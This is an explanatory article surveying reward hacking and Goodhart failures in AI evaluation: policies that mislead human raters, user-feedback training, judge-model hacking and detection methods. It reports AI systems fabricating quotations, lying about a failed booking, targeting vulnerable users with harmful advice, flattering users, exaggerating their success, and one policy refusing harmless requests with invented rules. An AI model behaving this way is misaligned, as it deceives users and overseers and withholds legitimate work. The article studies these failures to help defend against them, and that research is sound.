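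Keeping test items hidden prevents a model from memorizing the answers, but it doesn't help with the other two causal cases. A policy that has learned to write long answers will also write them for new prompts, and a student model will keep its teacher's style. Chatbot Arena gets new prompts every day, yet tuning a model for its voters can still raise the score.

Style controls help only with features that somebody has thought to measure. If Arena corrects for length and formatting, a company can still gain from a friendlier tone. Arena also keeps finding new biases. In May 2026, when it began to count votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary chats, it found that voters favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. It corrected for both. It had earlier turned style control off for its search leaderboard, because style affected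 those votes differently.

In the shared-cause case, a judge from a different model family helps only if its preferences differ from the teacher's. Researchers can check this with human labels, as they did with GPT-4.

To learn whether a feature is safe to train on, a developer has to change it deliberately. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang planned randomized trials of length and formatting for this reason. In such a trial, some voters would see the original answer and others would see the same content rewritten at greater length. If the longer version won more votes without being more useful, the developer would know before training began that a policy could exploit the difference.

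## Can training mislead human raters by selection alone?

Researchers can run a randomized trial of length only once they suspect that length affects ratings. But training can also make wrong answers look right in ways that nobody has listed, and raters who approve those answers will report that the policy has improved. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with real people. The result is early, and the policies were small, at about 7 billion parameters, but most earlier studies of reward hacking (raising a reward without doing the intended task) covered only automatic rewards.

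### Three rewards and two tasks

Wen and colleagues distinguish three things: correctness, the verdict of a human rater with limited time, and an automatic training reward that imitates such verdicts. Here correctness represents the intent, and the rater is the standard.

In the question-answering task, the policy chose between two possible answers to a question about a long passage (about 5,000 tokens on average) and argued for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had determined which answer was correct. In the programming task, the policy wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's unit tests, about 34 on average. Each unit test ran the program on one input and checked the output.

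For question answering, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments in an earlier study and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for programming, so they first observed how raters worked. Raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between raters. It predicted the verdicts better than the program's correctness did, which had a correlation of 0.49.

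After training, 35 people rated the question-answering outputs, with access to the passage and three minutes for each output. Ten students with Python experience rated the programs, with ten minutes for each and a tool for running their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from before or after training.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
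|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, earlier judgments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. A developer who relied on these raters would have reported a gain of 6 to 14 points that was almost entirely false. In the second row, the raters ended up doing worse than chance.

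Between 71% and 90% of the raters, depending on the training reward, made more errors on the trained policy's outputs, so a few gullible people don't explain the change. Laziness doesn't explain it either, because the raters used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540).

### How the failure reached the raters

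The policy trained only on the automatic rewards, never on these raters' verdicts, yet its wrong outputs became more convincing to the raters.

The explanation is simplest for programming. Training reinforced programs that passed two easy tests, and the raters also wrote easy tests. In one example, a program from the trained policy passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but the rater found its mistake because the code was clearly structured. The trained policy's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied more on their tests.

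A program written to pass one set of easy tests will often pass another, so the policy didn't need to predict the raters' tests to pass them, though Wen and colleagues suggest it may have learned to. Similarly, a reward model that gives high scores to confident arguments can train a policy to write them, and people who favor confident arguments will then approve. Before training, the policy's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, they were more consistent, and their invented quotations and statistics were more persuasive.

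This is causal Goodhart, because training changed the features that made outputs look correct without making the outputs correct. Fresh raters gave little protection because they shared weaknesses with the training reward. When the researchers rewarded true correctness, correctness rose and the policy misled raters far less often. The flawed reward therefore seems to have caused most of the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

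The experiment doesn't show whether the policy internally represented the raters or the fact that an answer was wrong. Wen and colleagues tested the policy with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, but it did little better than guessing. A similar probe had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write such code in response to a trigger. Perhaps Wen and colleagues' policy had no deception to find, or perhaps it represented deception in a form that the probe missed.

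### What the reward models could not see

The strongest criticism concerns the question-answering experiments. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models received only the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, not the passage, so they had almost no way to reward the correct answer.

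The policy could see little more, because the code cut each passage to roughly a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer. When the critics reran the original training, the policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time. It could raise its reward by arguing better, but it usually couldn't tell which answer was right.

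The critics then fixed the setup for the reward model trained on Arena votes. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, switched to a newer policy whose context window could fit it, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team replied that the limits were part of the design, since real raters often can't check a long document either. The critics object that the paper never mentions the limits. An appendix table does list the reward models' inputs without the passage, but it also leaves the passage out of the policy's inputs, although the policy saw part of it. A reader could easily have taken the omission for shorthand.

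The criticism seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF misleads people by default. Few developers would knowingly train a policy on questions it can't answer, with a reward model that can't check the answers. We probably can't infer much about a well-built system from the size of the effect in question answering.

This criticism is weaker against the narrower claim about selection. The human raters did have the passage, and they still approved more wrong answers after training. The critics did not repeat the human study, so they can't say whether their repaired policy also made its remaining wrong answers more convincing. They also ran a version with the new policy and prompts but with the passages still missing. Accuracy stayed close to chance without falling, and they concluded that reward hacking had disappeared. But approval can rise while accuracy stays flat, as Wen and colleagues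 had reported, and only a study with human raters could rule that out.

The programming result is more credible, though its experiment also had faults. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and the policy's programs could not exceed 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. The critics did not rerun this experiment and said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

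Together, the two studies suggest that selection can mislead raters when the training reward can't measure truth and depends on the same surface features as the raters' judgments. When the reward can measure truth and the policy can find correct answers, giving them may be the easier way to score well. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found the first pattern in another setting. RLHF increased the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. It also made four kinds of misleading language, including weasel words and unsupported claims, more frequent on a marketplace benchmark.

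### Hearts and goodbyes

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can encourage manipulation, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. Such feedback costs almost nothing to collect, but people give it for many reasons besides the quality of an answer.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot on the heart emoji that users can attach to a message. Only about one message in 1,000 received a heart. The researchers chose this signal partly because new users who gave more hearts were more likely to be active a week later. They trained a reward model to predict hearts, then checked it on ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained directly to earn hearts. The reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users.

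By the usual tests, this was an excellent reward model. The researchers then combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. For each prompt, the policy generated four answers and was trained on the one with the highest score. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight on hearts raised their frequency by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. The helpfulness score fell by 4% and 16%, respectively.

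The version with the larger weight also began ending conversations for no reason, sometimes saying goodbye in every message. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Users often give a heart as they leave, so messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive one. A goodbye had been a sign that a conversation had gone well, but after training the policy could produce one at any time.

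The goodbyes accounted for only a small part of the gain. If they kept their twofold advantage, the increase in their number would have raised the frequency of hearts by about 2%, but the actual increase was 28%. Most of the rest probably came from the more cheerful tone that the researchers noticed. It is harder to say whether that was a Goodhart failure, since some people want a warmer chatbot, especially for companionship or role-play. The fall in helpfulness is also a fall in another reward model's score, which doesn't directly measure harm.

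Even so, this is an unusually clear case of selection acting on real users' reactions. A correlation in the data and repeated choices among four answers are enough to explain the goodbyes, even if the policy did not represent why people give hearts.

### Learning whom to mislead

Simulated users let researchers study worse outcomes without harming anyone. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. (Carroll is also one of the critics of the RLHF study.) New behavior came only from random sampling. The model had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all the tests, but harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds.

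In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Admitting the error tended to get a thumbs down, and the policy learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. The policy stopped lying about the booking, but training now selected for a different kind of deception, talking users out of the trip, which the filter often missed.

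In a therapy setting, only some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful habits. Even when these users made up just 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while treating everyone else properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. An average over ordinary users would also look fine, since the chatbot would treat 98% of them properly.

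To do this, the policy had to respond to cues about the user, such as signs of dependence on the therapist, but it did not have to represent the user as someone who grades it. When the researchers asked a trained policy to reason before replying, it often justified harmful advice as good for the user and sometimes wrote openly about manipulating them. Williams and colleagues caution that this reasoning may not reflect how the policy chose its reply.

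The main weakness is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, so the experiments show what training does when such users exist but not how common they are. Paid annotators are also harder to exploit, because the policy usually knows nothing about the individual who will grade it. It can exploit only weaknesses that annotators generally share, as in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

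### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. An earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

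The model did well in OpenAI's automatic tests, though none of those required for release measured flattery. A trial with a small number of users also went well. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users seemed to like it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's user trials count thumbs up and thumbs down, among other measures, so the same kind of feedback that had helped train the model also helped OpenAI decide whether to approve it. The trial could show that users liked the answers, but it was poorly suited to detecting that the model had been learning to please them. The expert testers' judgments were a partly independent standard, but the company gave them less weight because they were impressions instead of numbers.

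The episode is weaker evidence about causes, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and had combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed a lot or a little. Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for flattery to its release process and said concerns about a model's behavior could block a release even when user trials looked good.

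### More time, better tools

Wen and colleagues' raters had little chance of reading what they were checking in the three minutes they were given. A passage of 5,000 tokens is around 3,700 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. More time would probably have helped, since readers without a time limit had set the correct answers. But the researchers did not vary the limit, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

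Several later studies have measured the effect of giving raters help from AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check sentences from Google's Gemini for factual accuracy. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, and individual raters were right on 75.1%. But people did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. Using majority votes from people on those sentences and the AI's verdicts on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

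The researchers then tried nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Showing raters the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its conclusions, raised accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3% and was the only method that clearly helped. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, they did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong, because they trusted it too much. The combined system reached 91.3% accuracy when it used majority votes from raters who had seen the evidence.

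In a later round, showing raters the evidence no longer made a detectable difference on the difficult sentences, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them worse. The raters had more practice by then and averaged 82.7% across all the sentences without help. Practice may therefore have helped more than any of the tools, though the rounds took place at different times.

When a policy argues for its own answer, the rater is in a similar position to someone with a single persuasive adviser. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared such an adviser with a debate between two AI models. The 507 participants judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology, and about half started with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8% with one adviser, and from 41.3% to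 57.6% after a debate.

The second change is probably smaller than it looks, because the debate group started below 50% and people who changed their minds at random would also have improved. The difference between the final scores, about 9 points, is a safer estimate of the effect. Combining several people's votes after a debate, weighted by their confidence, brought accuracy to 65.3%. Letting them discuss the debate before voting did not improve accuracy further.

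*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found debate better than a single adviser, this time for claims about COVID-19. Among people with mainstream beliefs who stayed wrong, confidence rose 20.0% with one adviser and 9.9% with a debate. But when Jain and colleagues showed raters two opposing AI fact-checks, accuracy hardly changed. Their version had one round, whereas Carro and colleagues used three.

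These studies measured how much assistance helped raters judge outputs from models that had not been trained against assisted raters. If a developer trains a reward model on assisted raters' verdicts, the assistance becomes part of the standard, and training can exploit its weaknesses too. For example, a policy might learn to favor false claims that many websites repeat, because a search would seem to support them. A developer could test for this by training one policy on verdicts from assisted raters and another on verdicts from unassisted raters, then having experts with no time limit count the wrong answers each group of raters had approved.

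## Can training mislead judge models by selection alone?

Developers can use a judge model's grades directly as the training reward, so judge models face more selection pressure than human raters. People have built attacks on judges by hand, but they worked out the judges' weaknesses themselves, so those attacks don't show what selection alone can find.

The simplest test involves no training. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems. The same model then judged the programs without running them, and hidden tests showed which ones worked. When Zhou picked one program per problem at random, the judge approved about 47% and 27% passed the tests. When Zhou picked an approved program for every problem that had one, approval rose to about 88%, but only 29% passed the tests. With 16 programs to choose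 from, the judge will usually approve at least one that is wrong.

### Training on a model's own verdicts

Zhou also trained a larger model, Qwen3-4B, on its own judgments. The model answered grade-school math problems in a format that left little room for reasoning, then judged its answers without seeing the correct ones. Training favored the answers it had accepted. On new problems, the judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

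The gap between approval and accuracy has a limit. If a is the policy's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and m the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

approval − accuracy = (1 − a) × f − a × m

The gap can therefore never exceed 1 − a. At 20% accuracy the limit is 80 points, and Zhou's policy reached a gap of 74. When Zhou let the models reason before answering, their accuracy was 76% to 88% and the gap was only about 9 to 13 points. A judge's leniency matters most on problems the policy usually gets wrong.

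The judge's verdicts seem to have caused the inflation. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge's leniency barely changed. But with a Gemma model as both policy and judge, the inflation appeared in only three of five runs.

Separate judges have the same problem. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small policies on similar problems with eight judges, in 12 combinations. Average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 points, while the judges' approval rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it. In the worst case, approval reached 100% as accuracy fell from 33% to 2%.

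Larger judges from the same family held up better. The table shows how often three Qwen2.5 judges accepted the smaller policy's wrong answers.

| Judge's parameters | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% |
| 3 billion | 27% | 86% |
| 7 billion | 16% | 47% |

It is harder to blame the judges for the smaller policy's lack of progress in accuracy, because it made no detectable progress even when Wang rewarded correct answers. The larger policy gained about 5 points with that reward, so the judges' verdicts probably kept its accuracy from improving.

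### How training finds a weakness

Most of these experiments use a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. For training to reinforce a trick, the policy must sometimes produce it and the judge must sometimes accept it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two rates into a number they call exposure:

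exposure = answers per step × share that use the trick × share of those that the judge accepts

Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step. It uses trick A in 2% of them, and the judge accepts A 60% of the time, so A earns about 3.1 rewards per step. It uses trick B in 1% of them, and the judge accepts B 90% of the time, so B earns about 2.3. The policy should learn A first, even though B fools the judge more reliably.

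To test this, Lyu and colleagues taught policies to produce 14 kinds of worthless answer at low rates, such as a lone bracket where the solution should be. They then trained the policies on judges' verdicts. Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, and each time the first kind of worthless answer to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have identified that kind in six of the 12 runs, and the rate at which the policy produced each kind would have identified it in only two.

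The formula has no term for what the policy represents about its judge. For simple tricks like these, selection is enough to mislead the judge. But selection can only reinforce answers the policy produces, and here the researchers had planted the tricks. Before that, the policy had produced such answers only 19 times in 174,760 attempts, and runs without planted tricks showed no exploitation within 300 steps.

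Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, and the way GRPO scales rewards helps explain this. If one answer in a group of eight earns a reward, its weight in training is about 2.5. If six of the eight earn one, each has a weight of about 0.5. On a hard problem, the answer that uses the trick is often the only one the judge accepts, so it gets the larger weight.

### One run in sixteen

Training sometimes produces a trick that nobody planted. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes one that emerged by accident during an unrelated project, which trained four models with each of four mixtures of rewards. In one of the 16 runs, Qwen3-4B trained only on factual questions from the HotpotQA dataset. GPT-4o graded its answers and could see the correct ones.

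After about 400 steps, the model's approval rate on a different set of questions, SimpleQA, jumped from about 5% to about 95%. On a fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the answers as correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. Su doesn't explain why the 95% and 31.3% approval figures are so far apart. The model had started writing longer answers with headings, bullet points and invented background sections.

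Random error in the judge can't explain this. Su had GPT-4o grade the same answers five times, and at least 95% received the same grade every time. Su also had GPT-4o add headings and bullet points to other models' answers without changing what they said, which raised approval by 7 to 13 points. This suggests that formatting influenced the judge, although GPT-4o may have improved some answers while reformatting them.

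The failure is causal Goodhart, because training added the formatting without improving the answers. Su then replaced the judge's long instructions with a five-line prompt and hasn't seen the problem again in many later runs. The shorter prompt may have helped, but the problem had appeared in only one of 16 runs with the original prompt.

### Misleading the gold judge

In all the cases so far, an independent check exposed the problem. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a case in which the gold standard itself failed, reported in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They followed Gao and colleagues' experimental design, using a large model as the gold standard and training smaller models to imitate it.

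The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it grades an answer from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues used about 164,000 graded examples to train judges from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some of these judges gave a grade immediately. Others reasoned first, having been trained to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its grades. They then trained three small policies on the judges' grades for up to 1,200 steps, and had the gold judge grade the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

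The judges without reasoning failed in the familiar way, with most of their policies eventually earning the top grade from the judge that trained them while the gold judge's grades fell. This happened with judges of every size, though with larger ones the gold judge's grades peaked higher and fell later. Neither a penalty for drifting from the original policy nor grading rules written by the gold judge prevented it, even though the rules raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the gold judge.

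Policies trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters also earned high grades from the gold judge, so the experiment had worked by the gold score alone. Their grades improved slowly at first, then rose sharply after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

The researchers then read the outputs of one policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it had stopped doing the tasks. Across the 100 examples they inspected, it consistently refused harmless requests, invented rules that supposedly prohibited them and added text praising its own refusals. The gold judge's instructions already told it to give very low grades to text crafted to earn a high score, and several attempts to strengthen those instructions made no difference.

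The same outputs misled a different judge on a public benchmark. Arena-Hard's creative writing section uses GPT-4.1 to compare each model's answers with those of a fixed Gemini model. The policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and just below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's difficult technical prompts. But another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts. That policy added requirements the user had never stated, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as genuine.

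We would expect the sharp rise late in training if the policy rarely produced the successful pattern at first, but Liu and colleagues didn't track how often it appeared. We also can't tell from high grades whether the policy represented its judge, which affects whether this counts as adversarial Goodhart.

### What the gold judge's reasoning passed on

The most informative comparison involves judges that reasoned but had never seen the gold judge's reasoning. Liu and colleagues trained these judges by rewarding grades close to the gold judge's. In the table, agreement is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

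| Judge used for training | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's final grades for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 4 billion, learned from grades only | 85.1 | Low |
| 8 billion, learned from grades only | 86.0 | Low |
| 4 billion, also learned the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8 billion, also learned the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

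The two judges with 4 billion parameters agreed with the gold judge almost equally often, but training against only one of them produced policies that misled the gold judge. That judge had probably learned the gold judge's weakness along with its reasoning, so a pattern that fooled the small judge would also fool the gold judge. The other judges had different weaknesses, so the gold judge's grades revealed when a policy was exploiting them.

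Imitating the reasoning made each small judge agree more closely with the standard, but it also made the standard less useful as a check. A developer who looked only at agreement would have chosen the highest-scoring judge, which had 8 billion parameters, but the gold judge later overrated that judge's policies.

Liu and colleagues conclude more favorably that detailed supervision of a judge's reasoning may be critical. Both readings fit the idea that these judges imitated the gold judge more fully, including its flaws. The experiment doesn't isolate the flaw, because nobody measured how the small judges graded such refusals before policies were trained with those judges. Learning the reasoning also wasn't always enough, since the gold judge's scores still fell for policies trained by a reasoning judge with 1.7 billion parameters.

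GPT-4.1 had at least some of the same weakness, although it wasn't the teacher for any of the small judges. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so a similarity between related models, like the one behind preference leakage, may have contributed. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) has a similar design, using gpt-oss-120b to evaluate policies trained by smaller judges, including gpt-oss-20b. Its grading uses detailed criteria, which may make the same trick harder, but it would still be sensible to read some of the outputs.

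*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) demonstrates more clearly how a flaw can pass from judge to policy. Yue and Vance trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer factual questions or say that it didn't know. Of the 750 training questions, 12 were about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire. The model already answered these 12 correctly, but a strict judge rejected 11 of its answers. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the 187 other former capitals it had known, although it could still name most of them when the researchers blocked the refusal.

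To check the cause, Yue and Vance set the 12 verdicts by hand. With a more lenient grader, changing all 12 from accepted to rejected raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%. By contrast, when a judge accepted a wrong answer, the model mostly memorized that answer for that one question. An error in a standard seems to spread when it concerns a kind of question the policy can recognize.

### Can developers catch it early?

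Liu and colleagues discovered the refusals by reading outputs. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, automate part of that work. Their test takes an answer and creates versions with different formatting but the same content, and versions with reworded or condensed content but the same formatting. It then measures how much the judge's score drops in each case:

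format share = drop from changing format / (drop from changing format + drop from changing content)

A high share suggests that the answer's score came from its formatting. People labeled 1,200 cases and considered 17.1% of them, or about 205, to be gaming. The method caught 78.6% of these, or about 161. Of all its warnings, 74.2% were correct, which implies about 56 false alarms.

Akter and colleagues combine this test with two others, one of which tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings. That correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over ten checkpoints when policies trained against GPT-4. Judges also become less reliable as policies improve, so a falling correlation alone doesn't prove gaming. The combined system gave its warning a median of three checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality. Its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms,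 was 0.734, compared with 0.687 for a method based on disagreement among reward models.

A test based on formatting can miss errors in substance. Zhou's policies learned to write wrong answers that were neatly structured and on average shorter than before, with arithmetic mistakes. Changing the layout of these answers would probably not have lowered their scores.

For such cases, Zhou recommends keeping a set of questions with known answers that neither the judge nor the training process can use. If the judge's approval rises and accuracy on those questions doesn't, the judge has become less reliable. Creative writing has no such answer key, so people have to read samples. That would have worked well here, because the policy refused to write essays and anyone who asked for one would have noticed.

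### Does a panel of judges help?

Panels of judge models make mistakes even when nobody is optimizing against them. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a majority vote of nine judges scored 77.7% on one dataset, while the best single judge scored 84.2%. On another dataset, the panel was wrong about 9% of the time even when all nine agreed.

Zhou tested a panel of three judges, one each from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, on answers from the policy that had trained on its own verdicts. The panel accepted an answer only if all three judges did. It accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards. The panel did help, since the Qwen judge alone accepted 91% afterwards. But by then the panel could barely tell correct answers from wrong ones, since it accepted only about 64% of the correct ones.

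Using the panel as the training reward made the problem worse. The panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%, and that of a fourth judge not used in training rose from 56% to 85%. Because the panel must agree, a trick that fools only one judge earns no reward. Training therefore reinforces only the errors that all the judges miss, which are also the most likely to fool a new judge.

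Majority voting has a similar weakness. Yue and Vance found that their judges tended to reject the same correct answers, so a majority vote of five judges still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers about former capitals. Policies trained on that vote refused 85% to 95% of the former capitals they had known. When the judges disagree, a developer at least knows which answers to read.

### Do known answers help?

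Giving the judge the correct answer removes much of the guesswork. When Yue and Vance did this, their trained models no longer refused questions about any of the former capitals they had known. But Su's judge could also see the correct answers, as could the judges in Lyu and colleagues' experiments. One of those judges accepted a lone bracket as correct on 63% of problems. Another, built to compare answers, accepted each planted trick on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy learned to exploit it. The reference answer therefore helps only if the judge compares the policy's answer with it.

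Reference answers can be too narrow as well. On one of Yue and Vance's datasets, the answer key used short strings of text and rejected 37% to 39% of the correct answers. In four of six runs that trained a Qwen model on that key, the model ended up giving the output "I don't know" for every question.

Zhou proposes making the judge write down its own answer before it evaluates the policy's, which requires no reference. In a sample of 128 problems, a judge told only to recalculate still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, but making it commit to an answer first reduced that to 1.2%. Zhou also trained a policy with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer and accepted only exact matches. That judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

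Having the judge commit to its own solution first helps only if it can solve the problem. On the programming problems, this reduced the gap between approval and actual success from 38 points to 23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap widened from 59 points to 64. The method also requires answers that the judge can match against its own, so it doesn't yet extend to creative writing.

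Known outcomes can still help with tasks that have no single correct response. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) used records of AI agents' successes and failures to improve a judge's instructions. On customer-service tasks, the judge then passed 11.5% of failed attempts, compared with 17.3% for a judge with generic instructions. The difference was three attempts, and the researchers tested the instructions on finished records, without training a policy against the judge.

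## Which failures need an optimizer that models the evaluator?

Wen and colleagues' policies misled human raters, and one of Liu and colleagues' policies misled a gold judge, but nobody showed that any of these policies modeled its evaluator. Regressional, extremal and causal Goodhart can all occur without such a model. Researchers disagree about how to define adversarial Goodhart, and whether it requires a model of the evaluator depends on the definition. The question matters because an optimizer that models its evaluator can get around defenses that work well against chance errors and learned habits.

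### Four routes to the same padded answer

Suppose a policy gives our rater, who favors length, a padded answer and gets a top grade. There are four ways this could have happened:

- *Blind search.* The developer drew 16 answers and kept the one with the highest grade. The policy had padded that one by chance.
- *Trained habit.* Earlier rewards reinforced long answers, so the policy now pads everything. If the rater's taste changed, the padding would continue until new rewards trained it away.
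- *Evaluator model.* The policy represents its grader as someone who likes length, and pads for that reason. If it learned that the grader now preferred short answers, it would start writing short ones immediately.
- *Separate goal.* The policy is trying to sell a product. It pads because long answers get its advertising past the rater.

The answer alone doesn't show which of these produced it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about the grader guide its behavior. They note that a model can keep earning high rewards without representing reward at all. Their definition covers both models that value the grader's approval for its own sake and models that use it to protect some other objective, so it doesn't distinguish modeling the evaluator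 from having a separate goal.

*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* draws a similar line between "reward-instilled reflexes" and "flexible reward-pursuit". Its main example is a coding assistant that exaggerates its success. The user can easily get the assistant to acknowledge that they dislike this, but it keeps exaggerating. The essay concludes that the behavior is a reflex, because an assistant trying to please the user, or even to fool a careless judge into thinking the user was pleased, should have stopped.

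### The least that each failure requires

| Failure | Minimum requirement | Human labels | Expert set | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Blind search | The top reward model wins partly through raters' slips | A filter for hard questions collects wrong answer keys | The best of four answers wins on the judge's noise |
| Extremal | Blind search strong enough to reach unusual outputs | Raters overrate 3,000-word answers | An answer meets every written rule and neglects the rest | The judge meets answers unlike any it was checked on |
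| Causal | An intervention, such as training that forms a habit | A chatbot learns to say goodbye to earn hearts | A policy learns to recite what the rules list | A policy learns to add headings and bullet points |
| Adversarial | An agent with its own goal and an incentive or the knowledge to act on the standard | A writer hides advertising in long answers | A developer tunes a model for the test to win customers | A vendor adds text that it knows the judge overrates |

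These are minimum requirements, and an optimizer that models the evaluator can make any of the failures worse. For example, a model that can predict that its judge will be unreliable on very long proofs could write one to exploit this, causing an extremal failure that blind search would need thousands of samples to find.

To use a model of the evaluator against an expert set, the optimizer has to predict what the answer key contains or what the grading rules check, because a fixed key can't be flattered or persuaded. With human raters and judge models, it can also predict what they will overlook.

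### Campbell's law with four answers

The writer who hides advertising in long answers fits the model in which the agent's separate goal is clearest. Manheim and Garrabrant name this model after the social scientist Donald Campbell, who warned that the more people use a quantitative indicator for decisions, the more corruption it attracts. In the model, the agent selects on A × X, where A is its own goal and X is the error in the evaluator's measure.

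Let A be +1 if an answer recommends the agent's product and −1 if it recommends a rival's, and let X be +1 if the answer is long and −1 if it is short. Assume that all four combinations are equally likely and equally good, so only length affects the grade. The agent submits only answers with AX = +1, which are the long answers that recommend its own product and the short ones that recommend a rival's. The rater keeps the long answers it receives.

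| Answer | A | X | A × X | Agent submits it | Rater keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, recommends the agent's product | +1 | +1 | +1 | Yes | Yes |
| Short, recommends the agent's product | +1 | −1 | −1 | No | |
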